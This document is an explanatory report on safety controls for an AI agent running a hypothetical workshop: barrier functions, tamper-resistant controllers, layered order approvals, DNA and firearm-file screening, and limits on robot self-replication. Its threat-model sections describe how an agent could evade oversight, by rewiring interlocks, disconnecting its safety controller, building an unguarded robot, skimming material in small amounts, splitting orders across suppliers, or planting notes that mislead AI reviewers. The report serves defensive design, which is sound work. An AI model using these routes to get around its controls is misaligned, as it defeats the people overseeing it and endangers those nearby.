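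Unlike a safety controller that its user can't change, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) lets the pilot switch it off. Because pilots had to accept the system, its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started the recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a takeover wouldn't annoy pilots if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover.

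An agent should have no such switch, and the safety controller's designers don't need to win the agent's trust, so the workshop can have the controller step in earlier than a pilot would tolerate. The workshop still can't ignore false takeovers, which cause the same problems as an interlock's false trips.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function restricts the agent's commands gradually, so the machine doesn't have to switch abruptly to a backup controller. The designer chooses a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

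d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

where *α* is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. Far from the edge, the safety margin *h* may shrink quickly. At the edge, it may not shrink at all. If the agent's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

Suppose the arm must stay at least half a metre from a person, and let *h* be the distance between them minus that half metre. The simplest choice is *α*(*h*) = *γh*, where *γ* is a constant. The arm may then approach the person no faster than *γh*. If *γ* is 2 per second and *h* is 0.3 metres, the limit is 0.6 metres per second. The controller leaves the speed unchanged if the agent commands 0.4 metres per second, but reduces it to 0.6 if the agent commands 1.5.

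The speed limit falls as the arm gets closer, to 0.2 metres per second at a margin of 0.1 metres. An arm that always moves at the limit has a margin of *h*(0)e^(−*γt*) after *t* seconds. Starting from 0.3 metres, it has about 0.04 metres left after one second, and in theory the margin never reaches zero.

A larger *γ* lets the arm work faster near people but requires it to brake harder. Staying at the limit requires a deceleration of *γ*²*h*. When *γ* is 2, this is 1.2 metres per second squared at a margin of 0.3 metres and 12 at a margin of 3 metres. An arm that can brake at only 4 metres per second squared would overshoot, so it also needs a fixed speed limit of 2 metres per second.

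The calculation so far assumes that the person stands still. If they walk towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second when the margin is 0.3 metres, the arm has to retreat at 1 metre per second to satisfy the condition. An arm that is already against a wall can't retreat. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require designers to show that an acceptable command always exists within the machine's limits, and recommend a backup controller in case the filter can't find such a command.

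### Turning laboratory rules into checks

Distance and speed are easy to put into a formula, but most laboratory safety rules are sentences in manuals. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, built a system that turns these sentences into checks on a robot's commands. A language model first converts each rule into six fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in household bleach, the result is:

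| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The receiving container holds nothing incompatible |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

Ordinary software then turns the fields into a check. As the robot works, the software records each container's contents, fill level and temperature. It compares each command with this record, then passes, modifies or blocks the command. This stage uses no language model, so hostile text can't persuade one to make an exception. If the software can't turn a rule into a check, it rejects the rule. A laboratory would need to review rejected rules, because the robot would otherwise work without them.

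Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules and paraphrased them to make 812 examples, which they used to train and test a small language model. When they tested it on rules from sources it hadn't seen in training, unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of simulated runs, compared with 39.5% for the same model before training. Unnecessary interventions fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. Both versions used checks, so the comparison shows only the benefit of translating the rules better.

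The trained system reproduced the exact condition for only 23.1% of rules, though some of its other answers may have meant the same thing. It was much better at identifying which actions a rule covers, and Yang and colleagues think this explains much of the improvement in safety.

A harder test used 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. The translated checks caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios, while checks built from the correct translations caught 54. The other 16, nearly a quarter, needed kinds of check that LabGuard doesn't have, such as one that tracks heat-producing reactions.

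Yang and colleagues also attached the checks to a simulated robot doing laboratory tasks. The checks changed fewer than 0.5% of the robot's control steps and didn't reduce its success rate on any task. The robot's success rate at heating a liquid rose from 33% to 47%, but results varied so much between runs that many of the smaller gains could be due to chance. LabGuard counted the violations in these tests, so the count leaves out any hazard it failed to detect.

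In a separate pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run and success rose from 10% to 40%. Much of the gain came from a filter that limits the robot's joint positions and speeds. It resembles a control barrier function but has no mathematical guarantee. All the experiments were simulated, and Yang and colleagues say the results don't establish that a real laboratory would be safe.

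### What "immutable" can mean

Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the decision module. This is hard to ensure if all three run on one computer, because an agent that gains control of the operating system may be able to alter them all. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

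*S3A* (2012) describes a version that protects against malware in the main controller by putting the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip. The chip is an FPGA, whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, so someone with the right connection may be able to reconfigure it and change the safety controller. In 2017, malware reached the safety controllers of an industrial plant, which were meant to protect the plant when other systems failed.

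"Immutable" can refer to several kinds of protection, and each leaves some way to change or defeat the controller.

| Protection | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only memory | The chip holds a program that no software can rewrite | Someone replaces the chip, or changes settings stored elsewhere |
| Physical key switch | The controller accepts a new program only while a person turns a key | Someone leaves the key in the programming position |
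| Signed firmware | The controller installs only software carrying its supplier's digital signature | A thief steals the signing key, or someone installs an old signed version with a known fault |
| One-way data link | Readings leave the controller, but no signal can come back | A technician connects an infected laptop |
| Separate power and sensors | The agent can't cut the controller's power or feed it false readings through shared equipment | Someone covers, moves or heats a sensor |

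A key switch should physically disconnect the circuit that writes to memory. If it only signals the software to block changes, faulty or malicious software can still make them. Read-only memory is little use if the furnace's temperature limit sits in an ordinary file that the program reads when it starts.

A one-way link also rules out a decision module that inspects each command, because the module has to receive data from the agent. A safety controller that relies on its own sensors can still work. If the workshop uses a decision module, it can restrict the incoming connection to a few fixed-length numbers, such as the requested temperature and heating rate, which gives an attacker much less to exploit than a general network connection would.

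### Repairing a controller that nobody can alter

Protection against tampering also prevents repairs. If the designer puts the wrong temperature limit in read-only memory, the limit stays wrong until someone replaces the chip. This is a serious drawback, because inadequate specification was a common cause of the incidents that HSE analysed. A correct limit can also go out of date. If the workshop starts hardening a steel that needs 560°C, a controller that stops the furnace at 540°C will end every run of that steel too early.

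Suppose a supplier finds a dangerous fault in the safety controllers of 500 furnaces. If the only way to correct it is to replace a chip in each controller, a technician who can replace four a day needs 125 working days. Until a furnace's chip is replaced, its owner has to shut it down or run it with the fault. If the controllers accept signed firmware updates, the supplier could correct all 500 overnight. But anyone who stole the signing key could also change the firmware on all 500, and might remove the safety limits.

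One compromise is to make the program and the outermost limits permanent, and let staff adjust stricter limits within them. Staff could tighten a limit from the operator's panel, but to relax one they would have to open a locked cabinet while the furnace is cold. A stricter limit can spoil the shafts if it takes effect halfway through a run, so it should apply from the next run.

The workshop can also keep a tested spare controller and swap the whole unit, but only when the furnace is in a safe state. It should then feed the new unit false sensor readings to check that the unit closes the right valves.

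Simplex reduces the need to change the safety controller, because improvements to speed or quality go into the agent. A short program also has fewer places for errors. A fixed program has a legal advantage too, since EU rules are stricter on safety components that learn. The workshop has only one furnace and somebody is there most days, so replaceable hardware is probably better for it than remote updates. A supplier with thousands of remote machines might reasonably choose signed firmware.

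### Faulty sensors and missing hazards

A safety controller that nobody can alter may still be working from false readings. If the arm's distance sensor reads 0.1 metres too high, the barrier function will let the arm get up to 0.1 metres closer to a person than it should. Designers can allow for a known error by adding it to the minimum distance, but this doesn't help if the sensor has failed completely or somebody has covered it.

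A safety controller may also fail along with the system it protects if both depend on the same component. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V that didn't yet have Auto GCAS crashed into the sea, and legislators pressed the air force to install the system faster. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. Auto GCAS gets its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it couldn't have acted if that computer had failed. The air force later said a computer failure could have caused the crash.

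Separate sensors, wired directly to the safety controller, reduce this problem. The designer also has to decide how the controller responds to missing or contradictory readings. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene if a system it depends on has failed, because a manoeuvre based on false data could itself cause a crash. The furnace controller should instead put the furnace into its safe state, since a needless shutdown ruins shafts but doesn't hurt anyone. If an agent cut a sensor cable, the furnace would then stop instead of continuing to run in a dangerous condition.

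Hazards that nobody put into the model are harder to deal with. AFRL says Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so it can't avoid a new tower that isn't in the database. LabGuard missed 16 scenarios for a similar reason. The built-in limits on force, speed and gas flow described earlier partly address this problem, because they also reduce the harm from accidents the designer didn't foresee.

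A safety controller can't determine a job's purpose from physical limits alone. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check has all the information it needs. Software can compare a plan with the user's wishes and the rules before the robot moves, but it needs sensor readings to judge whether the surroundings are suitable, and it can check the robot's motion only while the robot is moving. They therefore propose a separate check at each stage.

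These three checks look for different problems, so they don't back each other up as identical interlocks would. If each has a 99% chance of working, the chance that all three work is only guaranteed to be at least 97%. The proposal is a theoretical argument and has not been tested.

### Robots that can alter their own hardware

Most of the protections against reprogramming assume that the agent can act on the safety controller only through software. But the workshop's arm can hold a screwdriver, so it could open the controller's cabinet, move a sensor, or connect its motors directly to the power supply. Signed firmware does not prevent the arm from disconnecting the controller.

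The first defence is to keep the safety controller out of the arm's reach. The owner can put the controller and the contactors that cut the arm's power in a locked room, with only the power cable passing through the wall. If the arm cuts the cable, it loses power and stops. A wall protects the controller better than distance alone, because the arm can use tools to extend its reach. An arm that reaches 1.2 metres can touch something 2 metres away if it picks up a 0.8-metre bar.

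Some wiring has to stay inside the cell. The gate switch described earlier stops the arm if a wire breaks, but the arm could join the wires so that the gate always appears shut. A sensor that sends a changing coded signal is harder to imitate than a pair of contacts. The owner can also run the wires through steel pipe and use cameras to detect the arm working near them.

The second defence is to seal the equipment. A switch under the cabinet lid can cut the arm's power when the lid opens and keep it off until a person with a key restores it. The manufacturer can set the electronics in hard resin, so that removing a part destroys the circuit. Numbered seals are cheaper, but they only reveal tampering after it has happened. If someone inspects them once a week, the arm could run for up to seven days without a working safety controller. These measures also slow legitimate repairs.

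Both defences work only if cutting the power stops the arm, so they fail if it can plug itself into another socket or connect a battery. Mobile robots are a harder case because they carry their own batteries, and a robot with two arms may be able to reach nearly every part of itself. A designer can build the motor drives, the electronics that feed power to the motors, to work only while they receive a coded signal from the safety controller. Removing the controller then disables the robot. The robot could still replace these drives with ordinary ones if it can obtain them.

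The workshop's arm can assemble other arms, so the agent could have it build one with no safety controller, without tampering with the first arm's controller. No lock or seal on the first arm would prevent this.

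## Approving what is produced and in what quantity

The workshop's milling cell can make a rifle part with the same kinds of cuts it uses for a bracket. Every cut is within the machine's limits, so checks on individual commands allow it, and the safety controller doesn't react because nobody in the room is in danger. Somebody has to examine the production order, which specifies what to make and how many, to stop the rifle part. The same examination could catch an order for another robot arm.

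Quantity can make an ordinary order dangerous. A workshop with a hardening furnace needs a cylinder or two of ammonia, but a leak from fifty cylinders could harm people all along the street. A reviewer therefore needs to know how much the agent would make, as well as what it would make, for whom and from which materials.

### From order to finished batch

Suppose a customer wants 40 steel brackets. The agent writes the production order, which then needs five approvals from five different parties.

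| Step | Who approves | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Sales manager | Who the customer is, and whether they plausibly need 40 |
| Screening | Outside firm | Whether the design matches anything the workshop must not make |
| Release of materials | Storekeeper | Whether the steel requested is the right kind and amount for 40 brackets |
| Production | Machine supervisor | Whether the program makes the approved design, 40 times |
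| Release of the batch | Inspector | Whether the parts match the order and all the steel is accounted for |

Each approval should cover only what the approver checked, as the trapped-ion laboratory's tokens do. So it needs to include the order number and a fingerprint of the design file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

An early refusal wastes less than a late one. If the screening firm rejects the design, the workshop loses only the sale, but if the inspector rejects the finished batch, the workshop has to scrap 40 brackets. However, the inspector is the only one of the five who handles the finished parts. The others rely mostly on descriptions, many of which the agent wrote.

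The inspector can also compare the weight of the steel that went in with the weight of what came out. Suppose the storekeeper released 42 blanks of 1.2 kg each, including two spares, for a total of 50.4 kg. Forty finished brackets at 0.7 kg weigh 28 kg, the metal cut away from them weighs 20 kg, and the two unused blanks weigh 2.4 kg, so nothing is missing. A scale accurate to half a kilogram would reveal a missing blank, but not a 0.3 kg part that the agent had cut from the waste side of a blank. After a hundred orders, the agent could have 30 kg of such parts.

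In a workshop with three employees, some people will have to hold two of the five approvals. The storekeeper shouldn't also be the inspector, because one person could then hand out extra steel and sign that none was missing. The agent shouldn't hold any of the approvals.

### Batch release of medicines

Medicine makers in the EU have for decades needed a person to approve each batch before it goes on sale. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, someone with a scientific degree and practical experience. Before sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the manufacturer made and checked the batch according to the law and the product's marketing authorisation (the licence to sell it).

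The EU's manufacturing guidelines divide the release of a batch into three steps. Staff check the production records and test results, the Qualified Person certifies the batch, and the company may move it into saleable stock only after that. The guidelines also require the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other, so the manager who has to meet a delivery date doesn't also decide whether the test results are good enough.

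The Qualified Person needs the production records because testing the finished product can miss many defects. A common sterility test uses 20 containers, so if 1% of the vials in a batch are contaminated, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that every vial tested is clean. A record that a filter failed or a room was too warm may be the only warning. Factories also compare the amount of product with the amount of ingredients, much as the workshop's inspector weighs steel.

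Qualified Persons are employees or contractors of the manufacturer, so they aren't financially independent of it. But their legal duty is personal, and member states may suspend a Qualified Person who is under investigation for neglecting it. That gives them a strong reason to refuse a bad batch even when the company wants to ship it.

The Qualified Person system is harder to apply to an agent that designs something new for each customer. A Qualified Person compares each batch of medicine with a product that regulators have already approved, including its ingredients and manufacturing method. A workshop has no approved specification for a bracket that its agent has just designed. A Qualified Person also doesn't judge whether the quantity produced is needed. The US Drug Enforcement Administration does that for some medicines, including opioids such as oxycodone, by setting yearly quotas for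 national production and for each manufacturer's share.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, and a few of those sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Screening software compares each order with a list of sequences of concern, and the supplier checks that the customer is a real laboratory with a legitimate use for the DNA.

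Screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders was voluntary in the United States for years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the government's guidance back to 2010. The White House made screening a condition of federal research funding in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but an executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement, a national policy called NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

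The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes the new U.S. rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA strand), verify their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

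The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the list of sequences and tests the screening software, the supplier checks the customer, and the screener reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Because of this direct reporting, a supplier that wants the sale can't quietly ignore a warning. Before this arrangement, suppliers largely vouched for their own screening.

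Benchtop machines are the closest parallel to the agent's workshop, because a laboratory that owns one doesn't have to order from anybody. Under the new policy, the machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, though the policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The requirement applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back.

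The larger gap is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A federally funded laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, but this penalty doesn't deter buyers who have no federal funding. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. Large American suppliers have endorsed legislation of this kind, which would also bind competitors that now save money by not screening. In June, scientists and former White House officials were among those who called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

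Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the American rules may also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to American customers. The paper also describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand.

It is not yet known how well suppliers will screen under the new policy. NIST is to test suppliers and screeners with simulated attacks, but its duties depend on funding. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030, which would still leave one in ten failing.

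### Printers that refuse firearm parts

New York was the first state to require that 3D printers screen design files for firearms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 27 May 2026, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026). *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) calls for "blocking technology" that keeps a printer from starting a job until an algorithm has examined the design file and found that it wouldn't produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. The law counts machines that cut material away, guided by a digital file, as printers, so it would cover the workshop's milling cell.

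A companion section, New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), bans the sale or delivery of printers without this technology. Gunsmiths who hold both a state and a federal licence can still buy them, but only with the attorney general's prior written authorisation. The ban isn't in force yet and could take three years to start: up to 90 days to convene a working group, up to a year for the group to recommend standards, up to nine months for the state to issue rules, and another year before the ban begins. If the group finds that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group finds that it is.

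California's law, signed on 26 September 2026, is more tentative still. It depends on whether ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a standard for the technology (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026). The state's Department of Justice must start checking for one by July 2027 and may stop if there is none by July 2029. The department would have 24 months to issue its requirements, and the sales ban would follow a year later (*California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law*, 2026). If ASTM published a standard at the last moment, the ban might not start until mid-2032. Printers that people already own are exempt (Udinmwen, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, 2026).

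Other states have mostly relied on different measures. News From The States reports that Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, Virginia and Washington also tightened their laws in 2026, with measures including limits on sharing gun designs and making untraceable firearms.

In *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) tested the kind of detector these laws would need. They trained a neural network on small images of guns and other objects, and it classified 98.16% correctly. That is about one mistake in every 54 objects, which would frustrate people who print for a living.

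The detectors in Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* did much better. The researchers took 28 designs for one kind of part, which converts a semi-automatic pistol into a machine gun, and produced thousands of altered versions. They tested four detectors on a mix of these and ordinary objects. The best one computes a signature from the object's shape, and the signature stays the same when someone rotates or rescales the object. It missed two of about 4,000 illegal parts, raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary objects, and took about a tenth of a second per file. The method that the researchers describe as current industry practice, which checks files for exact matches against a list, did no better than chance.

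Zero false alarms in 1,000 tests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that prints 10,000 jobs a day might wrongly refuse 30 of them. The researchers want a rate below 0.01%, or one wrongful refusal a day for the same service, and say guaranteeing this would take 10 to 100 times as much data. The 4,000 illegal parts also came from only 28 designs, so the two misses are weak evidence of how well the detector would handle a design it has never seen. The researchers expect a completely new design to go undetected.

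The researchers conclude that the technology is ready. EFF, a digital rights group, calls New York's mandate unfeasible and harmful, and objects that the working group has no duty to be open with the public or protect consumers. The benchmark supports the researchers' conclusion for known designs of one part. But New York's law covers every major component of a firearm and requires determining whether a file *can* produce one, which is much harder than determining whether it resembles a known example. The detectors also had the complete 3D model, while a printer may receive only a long list of movements, from which somebody would first have to reconstruct the shape.

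### How much a second reviewer adds

Every screening method misses some bad orders. A second reviewer can catch some of these, but an order that looks harmless to one reviewer often looks harmless to the other. Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of bad orders, and an order goes ahead only if both approve it. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of bad orders (5% of 5%) get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses a third of the bad orders that the first missed, about 1.7% get past both, nearly seven times as many.

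| | Bad orders approved, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 500 |
| Two, with a third of the first one's misses shared | 167 |
| Two, independent | 25 |

In both two-reviewer cases, each reviewer misses 5% overall, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the difference between the cases. The workshop's owner has to give both reviewers the same set of planted bad orders and count how many get past both. The test at Anthropic described earlier did something like this with commands, and people caught fewer of the classifier's misses than they would have if the mistakes had been independent.

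Two copies of one AI model learned from the same data and have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a disguised order that fools one will usually fool the other. Suppose 4% of bad orders fool the model every time, and each of the rest has a 1% chance of fooling it. One copy then misses about 5% of bad orders. If two copies must both approve an order, they miss about 4.01%, because the second copy helps only with the chance mistakes. Ten copies would still miss about 4%.

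If two copies of the same model review an order, a note hidden in a design file that misleads one copy into treating the order as already cleared will probably mislead the other. The risk is greater if the agent placing the orders also runs on that model, because it can test an order on itself before submitting it. Giving the reviewers different instructions may help a little. Using a model from another company for one of the reviews is probably better, though the two models may share some weaknesses because companies train on much of the same public text.

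Reviewers differ most when they look at different things. The screening firm checks the part's shape, the sales manager calls the customer, and the storekeeper counts blanks. An agent that disguises a rifle part as a bracket still has to explain why a garden furniture company wants 40 brackets in hardened steel.

Adding reviewers also increases the number of good orders refused. If each reviewer refuses 2% of good orders, two together refuse up to 4%. A workshop that takes 50 orders a week would then refuse up to two good orders a week instead of one, so the owner may want to require all the approvals only for unusual products and large quantities.

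### Counting across orders and suppliers

A limit on each order does little if the buyer can place as many orders as it likes. Suppose a supplier may sell up to 10 kg of some hazardous material without a permit. An agent that wants 36 kg can buy 9 kg from each of four suppliers, all of which have followed the rule. The limit has to apply to the buyer's total:

*q* + Σ *qᵢ* ≤ *Q*

Here *q* is the new order, the *qᵢ* are the buyer's earlier orders from all suppliers in a given period, and *Q* is the most the buyer may have in that period.

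Quantity limits should apply over a rolling period that advances each day. If they reset each calendar month, a buyer could take the full amount on the 31st and again on the 1st. The register that tracks the total also has to reserve each order's quantity as soon as it approves the order. Otherwise an agent could place four orders in the same second, and each would pass because none of the others was on record yet.

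Deciding who counts as one buyer is harder. Agents that work for the same company need a shared total, and so do companies with the same owner. Materials that a buyer could substitute for one another may need one too. The workshop can solve the easier part itself by sending every purchase through one account that the agent can't bypass. That account can also keep the running total of steel that went missing 0.3 kg at a time.

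Somebody has to run a common register across companies. The new DNA policy partly meets this need, because many suppliers will report to the same federal authorities. But screeners report only the orders they flag, and a buyer who divides an order well may never trigger a flag. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns in the article by 王 that a buyer could spread purchases over several suppliers. The records that suppliers must keep would help investigators only after it was too late to stop a shipment.

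Suppliers also need to know about each other's refusals. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% do, a buyer who tries five at random has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one that doesn't. The group also wants to make it hard for bad actors to find out which suppliers are lax, but this doesn't help much if a buyer can keep trying. If every other supplier that screens learned of the first refusal, the authorities could at least start looking for the buyer after one attempt.

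However, a shared register would show which company is buying what, and competitors would pay for that information. Its operator could keep the totals private by answering suppliers with only "yes" or "no", but a supplier that received a "no" would still learn that the company has been buying elsewhere.

### RAND's proposals for autonomous production

All of these approvals assume that someone other than the agent controls at least one step. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, considers making that a legal requirement for the most dangerous products. It suggests that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials if the economic or social benefits don't justify the extreme risks. It also recommends that people monitor crucial points in every hazardous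 operation.

The main worry is that an attacker, or an AI system with aims of its own, could take over large numbers of robots at once. A plant that runs without people from raw material to delivery would then give the attacker everything needed to make and distribute something harmful. If a person has to release the finished batch, the attacker also has to deceive or coerce that person.

Vermeer and colleagues also propose that robots should have only the functions they need for their jobs, a rule taken from computer security, where it is called least functionality. They point out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Under their proposal, a robot that doesn't handle objects shouldn't have hands, and one that follows simple instructions shouldn't carry a computer powerful enough to run a large AI model. Anyone who wants to add a capability would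 have to justify it.

In the workshop, an arm that only moves parts between the furnace and the milling cell needs a gripper, but it doesn't need to hold a screwdriver or read design files. Removing those abilities would make it much harder for the arm to open the safety controller's cabinet. But the owner could then no longer use the arm for assembly and would have to buy a second machine or hire somebody. Vermeer and colleagues accept that this is a general problem, since the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. They see few, if any, restrictions that would reduce the risk without a meaningful economic cost.

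A ban on complete autonomy may be hard to enforce. Governments and companies would first have to agree that it is necessary, and malicious builders would ignore it. Even honest companies might comply with the wording and defeat the purpose. A company could employ one person to press "approve" all day at a chemical plant and correctly say that the plant isn't completely autonomous. A useful ban would therefore have to specify what that person must check, and guarantee that they can refuse approval.

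Inspectors would also struggle with the number of robots. If checking one robot takes half a day, checking a million takes 500,000 working days, or a year's work for nearly 2,300 inspectors. Far fewer sites make hazardous materials than use robots, and many of those sites already need permits, so a ban on fully autonomous production would probably be easier to enforce than a rule limiting every robot's capabilities.

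## Limiting how many copies a machine can make

An order for one robot arm can produce far more than one arm because the new arm can build arms too, whereas an order for 40 brackets produces only 40 brackets. Suppose an arm in the imaginary workshop needs a week to assemble another. If every arm keeps building, there are two arms after one week, four after two and 1,024 after ten. If the owner first worries after nine weeks and takes another week to act, half of the arms will have been built during that week.

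A limit on copying has to cover a machine's descendants as well as the machine itself. Approving production orders works if the agent has to submit one for every robot arm. But if the agent orders an arm that can build others, reviewers see an order for one arm, even though it may lead to many more.

### How fast machines could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this arithmetic to the whole economy. Today, a company that builds more factories also has to find people to staff them. If AI-controlled robots could do all physical work, they could build the factories, the machines inside them and more robots, so each round of building would enlarge the workforce for the next. Forethought expects this to happen through factories full of different machines that can together make every machine in the group, rather than through single robots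 that copy themselves.

The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought estimates that the first fully automated doubling would take about one year, based on two calculations. The first uses the output of American manufacturers, who produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, factories could reproduce their own value in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one year or less. The second calculation assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night at twice an average worker's pace. It would do $240,000 of work a year and earn back its price in five months. Adding the cost and time of building new factories raises the estimate to about a year.

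Later doublings would be faster, because products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. It uses animals as a guide to the eventual top speed: rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also cites fruit flies, along with duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. These examples show that such speeds are physically possible, but building robots requires industrial processes, such as smelting steel, that biological growth does not. Forethought calls its note rough, and the figures are not quite consistent, since an appendix concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years".

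Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it could also manufacture its workers. With 2017 production methods, output would double about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Binder still expects total production to take several years to double after suitable AI arrives, because the economy would start with few robots and too few machine tools to build them.

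Energy may limit how fast machines can copy themselves. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong objects that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels can supply the energy to build the copy. Binder finds that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

The supply of parts is a more immediate obstacle. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The world's current output of precision gearboxes would support about 500,000 humanoids a year, though Denain and Rivière expect that limit to rise. They leave the effect of robots building robots for later work.

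A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. This is closer to Forethought's view than it sounds, because growth from 16,000 to 100 million robots at one doubling a year would take nearly 13 years. It would take less than six if the doubling time halved after every three doublings, which is about what Forethought would expect if robots got cheaper as fast as goods in general. The disagreement is largely about whether growth would speed up and when it would start.

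How fast the machines copy themselves matters a great deal for inspections. If they double every year, inspectors who visit yearly will find at most twice as many as last time, but if they double every week, a single machine could in theory become more than a million by the twentieth week. A cap on the number of copies limits the total at any copying speed.

### Robots that help to build robots

In late 2026, people still do much of the work of building robots. Chen (2026), in *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, found one or two automated lines in the building where the Chinese company Unitree makes its motors. People at old-fashioned winding machines filled the rest of the floor. In the prospectus for its share sale, Unitree says assembly is "currently mainly manual" and describes the humanoid assembly work shown in its popular factory video as a pilot.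 The company made almost 32,000 robots in 2025 using machinery with a book value of about $1.7 million, or about $50 per robot.

Another Chinese company, UBTECH, opened a factory in Liuzhou in September that can make 10,000 humanoids a year. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026), UBTECH's own robots unstack, load and carry materials alongside human staff. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, adds that robots also help with testing and storage. But no humanoid there assembles another from start to finish. According to *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, specialised machines, robot arms and people do most of the precise assembly, and 10,000 a year is the plant's design capacity, not a guaranteed output.

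This could change quickly. In Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. The same article notes that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years in a dusty factory. A robot that assembles copies of itself from delivered parts would be about as capable as the workshop's arm, and its owner would need some way to limit how many it makes.

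### Limiting the rounds of copying

A generation limit caps the number of successive rounds of copying. Suppose every machine makes *r* copies in each round and keeps working afterwards. Each round then multiplies the population by 1 + *r*, so after *i* rounds a single machine has become

*P* = (1 + *r*)ⁱ

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, uses this formula to plan machines that would build industry on the Moon. If every machine makes two copies in each round, one machine becomes 3¹³, or about 1.59 million, after 13 rounds. A person asked to approve "two copies each, 13 rounds" might not realize the total would be that large.

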